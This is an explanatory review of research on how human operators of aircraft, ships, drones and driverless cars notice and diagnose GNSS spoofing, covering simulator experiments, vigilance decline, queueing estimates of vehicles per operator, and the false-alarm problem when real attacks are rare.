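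The ten-second advantage of the advanced pilots may be due to chance. Durieux and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the levels (F = 221.90), but that test appears to be a mistake. Comparing the three mean times with the level labels 1, 2 and 3 gives the same value to two decimal places. A valid test would compare the times of individual pilots, but the paper does not report the spread of those times.

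Experience seems to have affected how the flights ended. The researchers classified each outcome as a success, a failure or a danger, and found a significant association with experience (p = 0.005). They don't report how many flights fell into each class, so the study provides a response time but no hit rate.

The simulator made the attack on the first flight easier to notice than a real attack would be, because it could not falsify the moving map. Pilots could see their true track on one screen and the false course on another, whereas a spoofed receiver would normally feed false positions to the map as well. The pilots had also seen all three flight plans in advance, as they would before a real flight.

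The attacks on the other two flights were less like spoofing, because aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure, which counterfeit satellite signals do not alter. A pilot who saw the airspeed drop to zero had good reason to suspect an instrument. The researchers also left out air traffic control and all backup systems, either of which might have alerted a real crew.

On average, the pilots spent 70.7% of their measured viewing time on the group of displays that included the false readings. A researcher timed their gaze with a stopwatch by watching their eyes, so small differences mean little. Pilots who looked at those displays for longer tended to notice the anomaly later, but the correlation was only 0.189, so viewing time explains less than 4% of the variation in how soon they noticed it.

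A single analyst also judged whether each pilot showed signs of particular biases. The most common was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports one's first explanation, and it was about equally common at every level of experience. No second person rated the pilots for comparison, and Durieux and colleagues treat the judgements as exploratory. They are a reason to test for confirmation bias properly, but not reliable evidence of how common it is.

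### Seafarers in a simulated Istanbul Strait

*Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 61 certificated seafarers. Each took a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait in one continuous passage, on a full-mission bridge simulator that reproduces a ship's whole control room. The simulator introduced GNSS spoofing at a set time during the passage. Beforehand, the test group had a briefing on cyber-attacks as a possible remedy, and the control group had a routine briefing.

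The study's abstract reports that the briefed group did better on every kind of measure:

| Measure | Briefed group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Brain activity (EEG) | Higher vigilance (p = 0.027), lower stress and workload |
| Gaze | More cross-checking, less reliance on the main electronic display |
| Participants' own accounts | More awareness of anomalies and greater suspicion (p = 0.006 and 0.004) |
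| Overall performance score | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Outcome of the passage | A larger share of safe passages |

The p-values mean that chance alone would rarely produce such differences, but they don't measure how large the differences were. The abstract also does not give the share of seafarers who noticed the attack, or how long they took. The gaze result is perhaps the most useful, because an operator must cross-check to catch a silent attack. Mackworth's instruction to pay more attention had no effect, so it may matter that this briefing gave people something specific to watch for.

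A briefing on cyber-attacks just before a simulator session also gives participants reason to expect an attack. The briefed seafarers may have become better at recognising spoofing, or only more likely to suspect it. To tell which, the experiment would have needed passages without an attack, so that the groups' false alarm rates could be compared. Each participant made only one passage, and it included the spoofing.

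The setting also made spoofing easier to detect. The Istanbul Strait is narrow, so a seafarer can check the displayed position against the nearby shore and the radar. The crew of the yacht spoofed in 2013 could not make these checks because they were out of sight of land.

Seafarers differ in how much they use independent evidence, such as the view from the window. Bouyssou Chen, Nylin and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Eye-Tracking in Maritime Simulator-Based Training*, recorded where people looked during a simulated watch in heavy traffic without spoofing. Two experienced navigators looked out of the window 41% of the time, compared with 18% for seven students, who spent more time on the radar. Both groups looked at the electronic chart 7% of the time. Two experts are too few to represent all navigators, and avoiding other ships draws attention outside. But the result suggests that tests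 on trainees may underestimate how often experienced navigators look at independent evidence.

### From the simulator to an ordinary shift

Trainees may know less than working operators about where to look and what a normal reading is. But experience may also make operators trust the equipment more. The advanced student pilots had somewhat more confidence in GPS than the others, although the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.055). The mammography results also suggest that training does not stop people from missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

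The length of the tests probably matters more. The longest flight at Embry-Riddle lasted 15 minutes and each Duke session lasted 18, but vigilance usually keeps declining for 20 to 35 minutes. Complacency in the 1993 experiment also took about 20 minutes to appear. The Embry-Riddle and Duke tests therefore observed people while they were still fairly fresh.

Attacks were also far more frequent in these studies than in normal work, where an operator could go months without encountering one. The Duke participants faced eight in 36 minutes, or about 13 an hour, and the student pilots faced one on every flight.

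People in an experiment also expect something to happen. Before flying, the student pilots answered questions about their trust in GPS and understanding of its risks, which may have made some of them suspicious of it. Fear of a real accident could make working operators more careful than volunteers, and some pilots in the Embry-Riddle study took risks that would have been serious safety hazards in a real aircraft. But the wartime radar observers missed submarines even though they had strong reasons to stay alert.

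The simulator results probably overestimate how often an operator on a long, uneventful shift would notice a silent attack, but by how much is unknown. Measuring the difference would require inserting simulated attacks into ordinary shifts, at long and irregular intervals, without telling operators when to expect them.

More frequent practice might also improve detection. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the test. Nobody appears to have tested whether this is true of spoofing, or how long the benefit would last. Another approach is to schedule prompts, as the Duke software does, so that operators know when to compare the camera with the map and do not have to keep watch continuously. But most of those checks would still find nothing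 wrong, so the rare-target effect could remain.

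## Task load and the number of vehicles per operator

Comparing a camera picture with a map takes time, and an operator with several vehicles has to take that time from other work. Task load is the amount of work assigned to an operator, such as the number of vehicles and events. Workload is the effort that the operator experiences. Two operators with six drones each have the same task load, even if one finds the job much harder than the other does. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that, despite its name, doesn't measure task load. It asks people how demanding, rushed and frustrating they found a task, among other things.

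Too much work harms monitoring because an operator can examine only one vehicle at a time while the others wait. People also check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. Too little work also harms monitoring, because vigilance declines during long, uneventful watches. Giving a bored operator more vehicles doesn't necessarily help, since steering them around obstacles may keep the operator busy without prompting a search for attacks.

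### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can supervise. The standard formula uses two quantities. Neglect time, NT, is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to put it right. While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator has time to deal with NT/IT others, so

FO = NT/IT + 1

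If each vehicle needs 20 seconds of attention every 200 seconds, the interaction time is 20 seconds and the neglect time is 180 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.

Ten vehicles would take up all of the operator's time, and the arrangement would work only if each one needed help just as the operator finished with the last. In practice two vehicles sometimes need help at once, and one of them has to wait. The usual criticism of the formula is that it ignores this waiting time, WT. An amended version adds it to the interaction time:

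FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Neglect time depends on when a vehicle's performance visibly deteriorates, but a spoofed vehicle can appear to be performing well. A planner who measures neglect time on ordinary flights will therefore overestimate how long it is safe to leave a vehicle unchecked.

### Waiting times in a simple queue

Queueing theory gives an estimate of the wait. If n vehicles each need S seconds of attention every T seconds on average, they occupy a share ρ = nS/T of the operator's time. In the simplest model, the mean wait before the operator turns to a new event is

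W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ)

With S = 20 and T = 200, three vehicles occupy 30% of the operator's time, six occupy 60% and nine occupy 90%. The mean wait rises from about 9 seconds to 30 and then to 180. Going from six vehicles to nine increases the work by half but makes the wait six times as long, because an operator who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog.

The model makes several assumptions:

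- Events occur at random and independently of one another.
- They keep occurring at the same average rate, however many vehicles are already waiting.
- Handling times vary widely around 20 seconds, with many short tasks and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- One operator takes events in order of arrival, without breaks or any delay in switching between vehicles.
- The process has run long enough for the average wait to settle.

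Changing either the second or the third assumption makes a considerable difference:

| Vehicles | Mean wait, simple model | Mean wait if every task takes exactly 20 seconds | Mean wait if a waiting vehicle causes no new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| 6 | 30 s | 15 s | 13 s |
| 9 | 180 s | 90 s | 28 s |

The last column keeps the varied handling times, with an average of 200 seconds between the end of one event and the start of that vehicle's next. This model suits a driverless car that stops and waits for advice. The simple model better fits a drone that keeps flying and may meet a new hazard while the operator is busy elsewhere.

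A spoofed drone moves farther from its displayed position while it waits for the operator's attention. In the simple model, a drone flying at 10 metres a second after a 30-degree turn would move about 45 metres farther from that position during the mean wait with three vehicles, 155 metres with six and 930 metres with nine.

The simple model also halves the fan-out in this example. With five vehicles, the mean wait is 20 seconds and the amended formula gives a limit of 5.5 vehicles. With six, the wait is 30 seconds and the limit falls to 4.6, so the operator can supervise at most five. This estimate is cautious because the operator is dealing with other vehicles while one waits.

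These figures don't include time for routine checks against silent attacks. Suppose the operator also spends 20 seconds comparing each vehicle's camera view with the map every ten minutes. With six vehicles, the operator would be busy 80% of the time instead of 60%, and the mean wait would rise from 30 seconds to about 80 seconds. Nine vehicles would need 120% of the operator's time, which is impossible.

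### Three drones and six at Duke

The Duke experiment tested the effect of task load directly, since each participant supervised three drones in one session and six in another. Some of the other work increased as well:

| | Three drones | Six drones |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 6 | 9 |
| Spoofing alerts in 18 minutes | 6 | 9 |
| Hazard areas on the map | 21 | 21 |
| Vehicle damage | 9.6 | 31.4 |

Damage from flying through hazard areas more than tripled (p < 0.001). If the figures are totals for a session, part of the increase comes from having twice as many drones, and damage per drone rose from 3.2 to 5.2, or by nearly two-thirds. Zhu and colleagues define damage as a total but also describe these figures as averages. If they are averages per drone, damage per drone more than tripled.

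Participants who spent more time navigating had drones that spent less time in hazard areas (a correlation of −0.345). With six drones, participants had less time to steer each one, which probably explains much of the extra damage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that higher workload also made people slower to switch between drones, as an earlier experiment on the same simulator had found. That is plausible, but they varied task load and reported no workload ratings.

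Accuracy on flagged attacks did not differ significantly between the two sessions, but this is limited evidence that it held steady. If all the decisions were independent, a true fall of five percentage points would have had only about a three in ten chance of reaching significance, and even a fall of ten points could have gone undetected. The alert rate also rose by only half when the number of drones doubled, from one every three minutes to one every two.

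### Whether alerts protected detection

The alerts probably helped keep the extra load from reducing detection. Each one identified a drone and gave a specific question to answer, so participants did not have to keep searching all six for signs of an attack. Participants also had no short deadline, so a busy one could start a check late and still answer correctly, and the accuracy score would not show the delay.

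Accuracy in the counting task did not change significantly with load either. That task also had a prompt, the drone's arrival at a target. Hazard avoidance, the only one of the three measures that got worse, had no comparable prompt, so participants had to keep looking for hazards. Noticing an attack without an alarm is more like watching for hazards than answering an alert, so the result gives little reason to think that operators would catch silent attacks as easily with six drones as with three.

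The comparison does not isolate the effect of prompts. More drones meant more chances to hit a hazard, whereas the counting score was a percentage of correct answers and would not show how many targets participants failed to reach. An experiment that added and removed alerts at each level of load would measure that effect directly.

Queueing theory shows how an operator can respond quickly to one kind of task while others are delayed. The operator with nine vehicles is busy 90% of the time. Suppose security alerts take up 10% of the operator's time and other events take up 80%. If the operator handles everything in order of arrival, the mean wait is 180 seconds for both. If alerts go to the front of the queue, their mean wait falls to 20 seconds and that of the other events rises to 200, though the operator is just as busy.

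This protection may have limits, since the Duke participants who spent longer counting intersections judged fewer alerts correctly. But counting time explains less than 8% of the variation, and people who counted slowly may have been slower at everything.

The order of the sessions also mattered. Participants who started with six drones counted intersections more accurately than those who started with three (p = 0.028). Zhu and colleagues suspect fatigue, because the group that started with six did worse in its second session, which should have been easier. Practice or chance differences between the groups could also have contributed. If people tire after one 18-minute session, the experiment can't show how many drones they could supervise for a whole shift.

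### Independent and connected tasks

The effect of extra vehicles also depends on whether their tasks affect one another. ASSURE (2021), a group of universities that carries out research for the FAA, ran separate experiments on loosely and tightly coupled tasks to find out what affects how well one person can supervise several drones. Parcel deliveries are loosely coupled, because each drone can usually finish its job whatever happens to the others. Tightly coupled tasks require drones to coordinate, so one that strays can disrupt the whole group. The queue example fits only loosely coupled tasks, because a single spoofed drone in a coordinated group could produce several events at once.

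### Drones per pilot in 2026

Commercial drone companies already have permission for far higher ratios than the one to six tested at Duke. Wing, the delivery company owned by Alphabet, operates under limits that Raju (2026), in *Wing Drone Delivery*, set out for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization in May:

| Approval | Drones per pilot |
|---|---|
| United States, air carrier rules (Part 135) | 32 |
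| Australia, operator's certificate | 50 |
| United States, small drone rules (Part 107) | 100 |

The air carrier approval also limits each pilot to six "nests", the sites from which Wing launches its drones. Zipline (2026), another delivery company, lists a ratio of one pilot to 100 aircraft among its approvals. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) lets a Zipline pilot operate more than one small drone at once beyond visual line of sight (too far away for the pilot to see). Australia's regulator, CASA, also considers applications for such operations, and its *Remotely piloted aircraft systems* (2024) includes guidance on how to apply.

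These figures are maximums, and a pilot may often have fewer drones in the air. The same company's limits also differ threefold between two sets of American rules, so they can't all reflect a single measured limit on human attention.

The United States is preparing general rules, known as Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that, under the proposal, companies would employ flight coordinators to monitor individual flights and operations supervisors to oversee safety. One coordinator could oversee several aircraft, according to the drone software company AirData. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the federal Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July and that the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue it.

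High ratios are possible because the pilot has little to do for each drone. Wing says that individual flights need no human interaction, since the system plans its own routes, checks its own condition and flags problems. Pilots oversee whole service areas. In the fan-out formula, this means that neglect time is very long and interaction time is zero for most flights.

Routine checks for silent spoofing would change that calculation. Wing's drones cruise at 104 kilometres an hour and deliver up to 10 kilometres away, so a return flight at full range takes about 12 minutes. With 32 drones constantly in the air, a pilot who spent 20 seconds comparing each flight's camera with the map would spend 89% of the time on these checks. With 100 drones, the checks would need nearly three full-time people. At such ratios a pilot has time to investigate drones that the system flags, but not to check regularly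 for attacks it misses.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Each agent presumably had fewer cars on the road, since some of the fleet would have been charging or parked. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour an agent was on duty.

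Waymo does not publish an official ratio of operators to vehicles, and it classed such ratios as confidential in its reply to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, found that no federal standards govern the work of remote staff and that all seven companies refused to disclose how often these staff intervene. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate how busy an agent is or how many more cars one could support.

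The figure of 43 is also not a monitoring ratio. Waymo says its agents do not continuously watch any car or group of cars. When a car sends a question, an available agent from a shared pool answers it, usually within seconds. Most of the time the car resolves the question before the answer arrives. According to Tesla's reply, its remote staff watch a queue of help requests and can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them.

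This arrangement uses people's time efficiently, but it offers little defence against spoofing that the car does not detect. A car that has accepted a false position may never send a request, so no agent would look at its cameras. Hiring more agents would shorten the queue but would not solve this problem. Somebody would need the time and authority to inspect cars that had not sent a request in order to catch such an attack.

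Companies differ in how they manage load and fatigue. Zoox says in its reply that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, adds staff, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service is an effective way to prevent the steep rise in waiting times when an operator is almost fully occupied. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The driverless-truck company Aurora assigns 12-hour shifts with breaks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Neither May Mobility nor Aurora reports how accurate its staff are at the end of a shift.

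### When many vehicles need help at once

The assumption that events are independent failed in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and the company temporarily suspended its service in the area.

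Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Agents might have had to move particular cars first to clear them, which is difficult if the queue treats every car as a separate case and sends each request to whichever agent is free.

Spoofing can produce a similar surge because one transmitter may affect every receiver within range. If an attack triggered alerts on all 32 drones under one pilot and each check took 20 seconds, the drones would wait an average of 310 seconds to be checked, and the last would wait 620. At Wing's cruising speed, a drone travels about 9 kilometres in 310 seconds, nearly its full delivery distance. With 100 drones, the average wait would be 16.5 minutes, longer than a typical return flight.

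The pilot could avoid most of this delay by treating the alerts as one event. Simultaneous alerts across a small area are evidence of interference, and the pilot could use a single command to stop every affected drone from relying on GPS. But the command would also affect any drones with false alerts, and it would help only if the drones could navigate another way or land safely without GPS. After the power cut, Waymo chose to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they would send fewer requests.

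## Telling an attack from an ordinary fault

An operator who reaches the right vehicle in time and sees that something is wrong still has to work out why. If a drone's camera image doesn't match the map, the cause could be spoofing, but it could also be a frozen video feed, a faulty compass or an outdated map. Durieux and colleagues expected that student pilots who saw their airspeed reading suddenly drop might wrongly blame the engine.

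That is a sensible first guess, because faults are usually much more common than attacks. If these are the only two explanations for an observation E, the odds of an attack are

P(attack | E) / P(fault | E) = [P(E | attack) / P(E | fault)] × [P(attack) / P(fault)]

If faults are 100 times as common as attacks, a reading that is equally likely to result from either has about a 1% chance of coming from an attack. Even a reading that is 20 times as likely to result from an attack as from a fault has only about a 17% chance. To have good reason to suspect spoofing, an operator needs very distinctive evidence or grounds for thinking that attacks are common in the area, such as recent reports from other crews.

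### How people detect deception

Grazioli (2004), in *Where did they go wrong?*, used a model of how people detect deception to explain why internet users fall for false websites. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, applied it to aviation. The model has four steps:

1. **Activation:** a person compares what they observe with what they expect, and a mismatch draws their attention.
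2. **Hypothesis generation:** they think of possible explanations for the mismatch.
3. **Hypothesis evaluation:** they test each explanation against a criterion drawn from their knowledge of the subject.
4. **Global assessment:** they combine the explanations they have accepted and decide whether the information is deceptive.

An operator can notice a mismatch and still miss the attack because they never consider one as an explanation. On the yacht spoofed in 2013, for example, the false drift looked just like drift from an ocean current. An operator can also suspect an attack but not know how to test for one.

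Experiments with internet users suggest that people often miss deception because they evaluate the clues poorly. Grazioli and Wang (2001), in *Looking Without Seeing*, found that consumers noticed clues that a website might be deceptive but could not evaluate and combine them correctly. In Grazioli's later experiment, 80 business students visited either a real commercial website or a copy with six deceptive changes, such as forged praise from authoritative sources. Prompting students to consider deception helped only a little. Those who detected the deception were clearly better at evaluating that possibility than those who missed it.

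The results may not carry over directly to operators, because a student judging a website has no vehicle to control and can take their time. But they suggest that operators need to learn that spoofing exists and also which checks distinguish it from a fault.

### Clear and ambiguous cues

The difficulty of the evaluation depends partly on the cue. Gontar and colleagues use a 1993 model by Orasanu and others, which classifies situations by how clear the cue is and whether there is one prescribed response, several to choose from, or none. Workload is heaviest when the cue is ambiguous and pilots have to invent a response.

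A hydraulic leak is a relatively easy problem for pilots. An alert reports low pressure, the pilots have a checklist, and they can expect a second alert when the fluid runs low. They also know roughly how the leak will affect the rest of the flight. In an attack, pilots may have no clear cue that anything has been falsified. They don't know which other readings they can trust, whether a checklist will help or what will go wrong next.

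Faults and attacks can also look alike to software. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) presents a method that compares computer logs and physical measurements with known patterns. In two of its examples, the later events and the labels the method gave them were the same. The method classified one example as a system fault and the other as an injection of false data because of a difference near the start of the chain of events. Someone who saw only the later effects would have had little basis for telling them apart.

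### What counts as suspicion

Psychologists who study automation use "suspicion" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, where it can mean simply doubting a reading. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation*, a 2017 report for the US Air Force by Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, relies on a definition that Bobko and two others published in 2014. To be suspicious in this sense, an operator must be uncertain, be actively thinking about what might be going on, and perceive that somebody may have malicious intent, all at the same time.

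One of the report's questionnaires illustrates the difference by asking people to imagine that their computer is running slowly. Someone who carries on working shows trust. Someone who tries to think of reasons is uncertain and mentally active, but may have only technical causes in mind. Someone who worries about a hacker also perceives malice. The questionnaire classes being certain that something is very wrong and immediately shutting the computer down as paranoia. A person who responds this way is no longer suspicious in this sense, because the uncertainty has gone.

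The Air Force report also describes an experiment in which 261 students chose routes for a simulated military convoy with advice from software. The training warned them all that enemy agents might have hacked the software. Students who always received bad advice were generally the most suspicious, although the researchers had expected inconsistent advice to have that effect.

The students learned after every choice how good their route had been. The operator of a spoofed vehicle gets no such feedback, and the display may show the vehicle performing well. Operators would probably be much less suspicious of bad information that appears to produce good results.

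Extra mental work, such as calculating fuel needs against a time limit, made the students less suspicious overall. They spent less effort on alternative explanations, but their uncertainty did not fall significantly. Workload explained only about 3% of the variation in suspicion. If the same effect occurs in operators, a busy operator might still feel unsure about a reading but be less likely to ask whether somebody had falsified it.

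### Pilots and a false radio beacon

Gontar and colleagues tested whether a warning helps pilots who encounter a falsified signal. They told 22 pilots that the study concerned cockpit design and had them fly an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator. They later excluded one pilot who did not meet the entry requirements, leaving ten in the group under attack and 11 in the other group.

The approach used a radio beacon on the ground. A needle in the cockpit points towards the beacon and swings round when the aircraft passes over it. Pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching the beacon, so the needle should not have swung. For the attack group, it swung 8 miles out, as if the aircraft had just flown over the beacon. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the pilot turned before the 3.8-mile point.

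Each pilot flew two test flights, with three ordinary flights around them to disguise the purpose. On one of the test flights, air traffic control warned the pilot of a suspected cyber-attack that might have compromised the aircraft's systems. The controller then banned further radio contact for security reasons, so the pilot could not ask questions. The warning was false for the group that was not under attack.

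After each flight, pilots rated their workload on a version of the NASA-TLX questionnaire, from 0 to 100:

| Situation | Correct decisions | Average workload |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, with warning | 7 of 10 | 41.7 |
| Attack, no warning | 4 of 10 | 48.9 |
| No attack, false warning | 8 of 11 | 37.0 |
| No attack, no warning | 11 of 11 | 24.1 |

Six of the ten pilots who met the attack without a warning turned too early. They had noticed the needle swing but, according to Gontar and colleagues, thought they had overshot the beacon, an ordinary mistake that would explain the swing. The researchers concluded that pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when they tried to solve the problem.

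The four pilots who decided correctly may not have recognised the attack. Pilots also had instruments showing their distance from beacons. If those were still accurate, a pilot could have trusted the distance over the needle without knowing why the two disagreed. The scores therefore measure how often pilots made the right turn, not how often they identified the cause.

The warning's effect on decisions was not statistically significant. By the type of test the researchers used, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 7 and 4 out of 10 more than a third of the time, and one as large as that between 8 and 11 out of 11 about one time in five. The benefit and the harm also cancelled out, as 15 of 21 decisions were correct both with and without a warning. If both effects were real and the two kinds of error were equally serious, at least 48% of warnings would have to be true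 for warnings to do more good than harm.

The warning's wording may have limited its benefit. It directed pilots' attention to the aircraft's own systems, but the simulated attack was on a ground beacon. Pilots said afterwards that they wanted to know which components were affected and what the consequences might be. A warning that named the beacon would have given them something specific to check.

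The evidence that false warnings increase workload (p = 0.003) is stronger than the evidence that true warnings reduce it. The reduction from 48.9 to 41.7 was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which checks for a difference in one direction. It would not have been significant in the two-tailed test the researchers generally used elsewhere.

Looking for a cause also took attention away from flying. In the 25 seconds after the attack began, pilots without a warning spent 35% of their measured viewing time on the basic flying instruments, compared with 60% for unwarned pilots who were not under attack. Among pilots not under attack, a false warning reduced this share to 39%. An operator with several vehicles might similarly neglect the others while investigating one.

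Across both flights, pilots under attack decided correctly 11 times out of 20, compared with 19 out of 22 for the other group (p = 0.04). That test treats two flights by the same pilot as independent, which they probably were not. Despite random assignment, the groups also differed greatly in experience, averaging 6,063 flying hours in the attack group and 951 in the other.

If experience helps, the study may understate the attack's harm. But experienced pilots might also have been quicker to accept a needle swing as the familiar sign of passing a beacon. The difference in hours doesn't distort the comparison between warned and unwarned flights, because the same pilots flew both. However, every pilot in the attack group saw the false needle swing twice, so some may have learned from the first flight.

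### Air Force officers and a ground vehicle

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, studied a task closer to supervisory control. They had 32 Air Force officers work through eight scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle and a detector, called a sentinel, that could alert them to cyber-attacks. The sentinel missed an attack in some scenarios and raised a false alarm in others. The researchers rated how desirable each officer's response was and timed it.

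When the sentinel missed an attack, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions varied widely. The researchers rated 17.2% of responses as less desirable and classed 21.9% as showing over-reliance. When the alert was false, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable.

These percentages match 11, 14 and 61 responses out of 64, which suggests each officer faced two scenarios of each kind. If the first two categories don't overlap, about 39% of responses to missed attacks had one of these problems. The officers were therefore much better at dismissing a false alert than at responding to an attack the sentinel had missed.

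False alerts seem to have done less harm here than the false warning did to the pilots in Gontar's study, three of whom turned at the wrong point. This may be because the officers were supervising a vehicle and could look for more information, while the pilots had to fly by hand and could not question the controller.

More suspicious officers gave worse and slower responses overall. This does not show that suspicion caused the poor performance, because an attack without an alert is difficult and could both arouse suspicion and lead to slow or poor decisions. Making operators less suspicious would not make such an attack any easier.

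An alert alone did not increase suspicion, but an attack combined with an alert did. Gay's doctoral dissertation on the research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that an alert prompts operators to search more widely and that what they find may then make them suspicious. This would explain why false alerts caused so few problems, since a search after a false alert should turn up nothing wrong.

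The two accounts are harder to reconcile on speed. The dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that more suspicious officers responded faster. The article links suspicion with slower responses. The dissertation may have given faster responses higher scores, which would make the two findings agree, but its abstract doesn't explain the measure.

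### When one response suits both causes

An operator doesn't always need to know the cause before acting. Suppose that p is the probability of an attack, L the extra harm from treating an attack as a fault, and C the extra cost of treating a fault as an attack. Treating the problem as an attack is better on average if

p·L > (1 − p)·C, or p > C/(C + L)

If mistaking an attack for a fault would do 19 times as much harm as mistaking a fault for an attack, the operator should follow the attack procedure once the chance of an attack exceeds 5%, even if a fault is still far more likely. If the same action is best in both cases, the operator can take it before working out the cause.

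Abandoning a landing is often safe whether the transmitter guiding the aircraft is faulty or under attack. In *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), 30 Airbus pilots flew a simulated approach on which a false radio signal guided them about 107 metres too high. No alarm sounded, but once below the cloud, pilots could compare the guidance with lights beside the runway. Four landed because they could see well enough to correct their height, and the other 26 broke off the approach and climbed away.

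By the researchers' figures, however, abandoning a landing and making a second approach uses about 357 kilograms of extra fuel in a Boeing 737-800, not counting any additional time in the air. Some pilots pointed out that an aircraft low on fuel might have only one more attempt.

The cause mattered more when the pilots chose how to make their next approach. Eight kept using the sideways guidance from the same landing system because they believed that only the vertical guidance was wrong. Nine switched to a GPS approach. Both choices are sensible after a fault, since the failure of one transmitter is little evidence that others have failed. But an attacker who can falsify one signal may be able to falsify others, so the six pilots who landed by sight and the two who relied on controllers' radar were better protected. The other choices were not necessarily reckless, because attacking several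 systems would cost more and carry a greater risk of detection.

All the pilots handled their aircraft safely. Unlike the pilots in Gontar's experiment, they knew that the study concerned cyber-attacks, but they did not know which systems would be affected or when. Smith and colleagues concluded that training for faults helped pilots manage the attacks but might not help them diagnose the cause. They argued that crews should handle faults and attacks in much the same way, with extra training for cases where an attack behaves differently from a fault.

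### When the fault procedure does harm

A procedure designed for faults can be dangerous if an attacker knows that operators will follow it. The crew of the *White Rose of Drachs*, for example, took the yacht off course by making a normal correction for drift.

Another of Smith's scenarios used false warnings of nearby aircraft. When the collision-avoidance system instructs pilots to climb or descend, they must obey within seconds. All but one of the pilots obeyed while the system was set to give instructions, even though no other aircraft was there. These manoeuvres can injure people who are not wearing seat belts, or bring the aircraft too close to real traffic. The pilots had no checklist for false instructions, and 28 of the 30 thought the attack had made the flight less safe.

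Switching to a backup can also fail. If each of two GPS receivers breaks down on one flight in a thousand, independently of the other, both will break down on only one flight in a million. A second receiver therefore protects well against a fault in the first. But one transmitter can give both receivers the same false position, as happened with the yacht's two antennas, and the operator might then take their agreement as confirmation of the position. A backup that doesn't use satellite signals, such as a radar fix on a coastline, protects against both a broken receiver and a spoofed one.

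In interviews, sailors preferred to deal with the immediate danger first. *Batten the Hatches* (Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 people who had worked on US Navy and Coast Guard ships how they would respond to several problems, including GPS spoofing in clear weather. Their answers followed the routines that crews practise for physical emergencies. The paper concludes that relying on these routines makes ships resilient but can make crews slower to attribute a problem to an attack and contain it.

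Training may contribute to the delay. Seventeen of the 20 participants described their cybersecurity training as absent, poor or a low priority, while 13 described their training for physical threats as robust. Von Brock and colleagues asked hypothetical questions and recruited half of the participants through professional connections, so the interviews can't show how long a real crew would take to identify an attack.

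The delay may do little harm to the ship itself if the crew has already slowed down and begun to navigate by landmarks. It matters more to other vessels within range of the same transmitter, whose crews may still trust their displays. The ship's crew can help them by immediately reporting that its satellite position disagrees with what it can see, even if it isn't certain of the cause.

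## False alarms and attacks that provoke them

A crew that reports every mismatch between its instruments and the view outside will sometimes report spoofing when there is none. One false alarm does little harm, but a long run of them can lead people to ignore the next report. The number of false alarms depends on both how common attacks are and how carefully people check.

### When most confirmed attacks are false

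The Duke participants recognised 78% of real attacks and wrongly confirmed 16% of false alerts. If a share p of all alerts are real, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a confirmed attack is real:

P(real | confirmed) = 0.78p / [0.78p + 0.16(1 − p)]

In the experiment, 53% of alerts were real, so about 85% of the alerts operators confirmed were real. Suppose instead that only 1% of alerts are real. Out of 1,000 alerts, 10 are real, and the operator confirms about 8 of them. The operator also confirms 16% of the 990 false alerts, or about 158. Fewer than 5% of the confirmed alerts are then real, even though the operator is just as skilful.

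| Alerts that are real | Confirmed attacks that are real | Dismissed alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (Duke) | 85% | 23% |
| 10% | 35% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.26% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Better checking helps, but it would have to improve greatly. For half the confirmed attacks to be real when p is 1%, an operator with the same hit rate could wrongly confirm only about 0.8% of false alerts, a twentieth of the rate at Duke. If a second person checked each confirmed attack, and the two people's mistakes were independent, about 19% of the attacks both confirmed would be real, but they would both confirm only 61% of real attacks.

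Operators could also require stronger evidence before confirming an attack, but at p = 1% the criterion that gives the most correct answers is so strict that they would miss nearly all real attacks. Only about 64% of the attacks they did confirm would be real.

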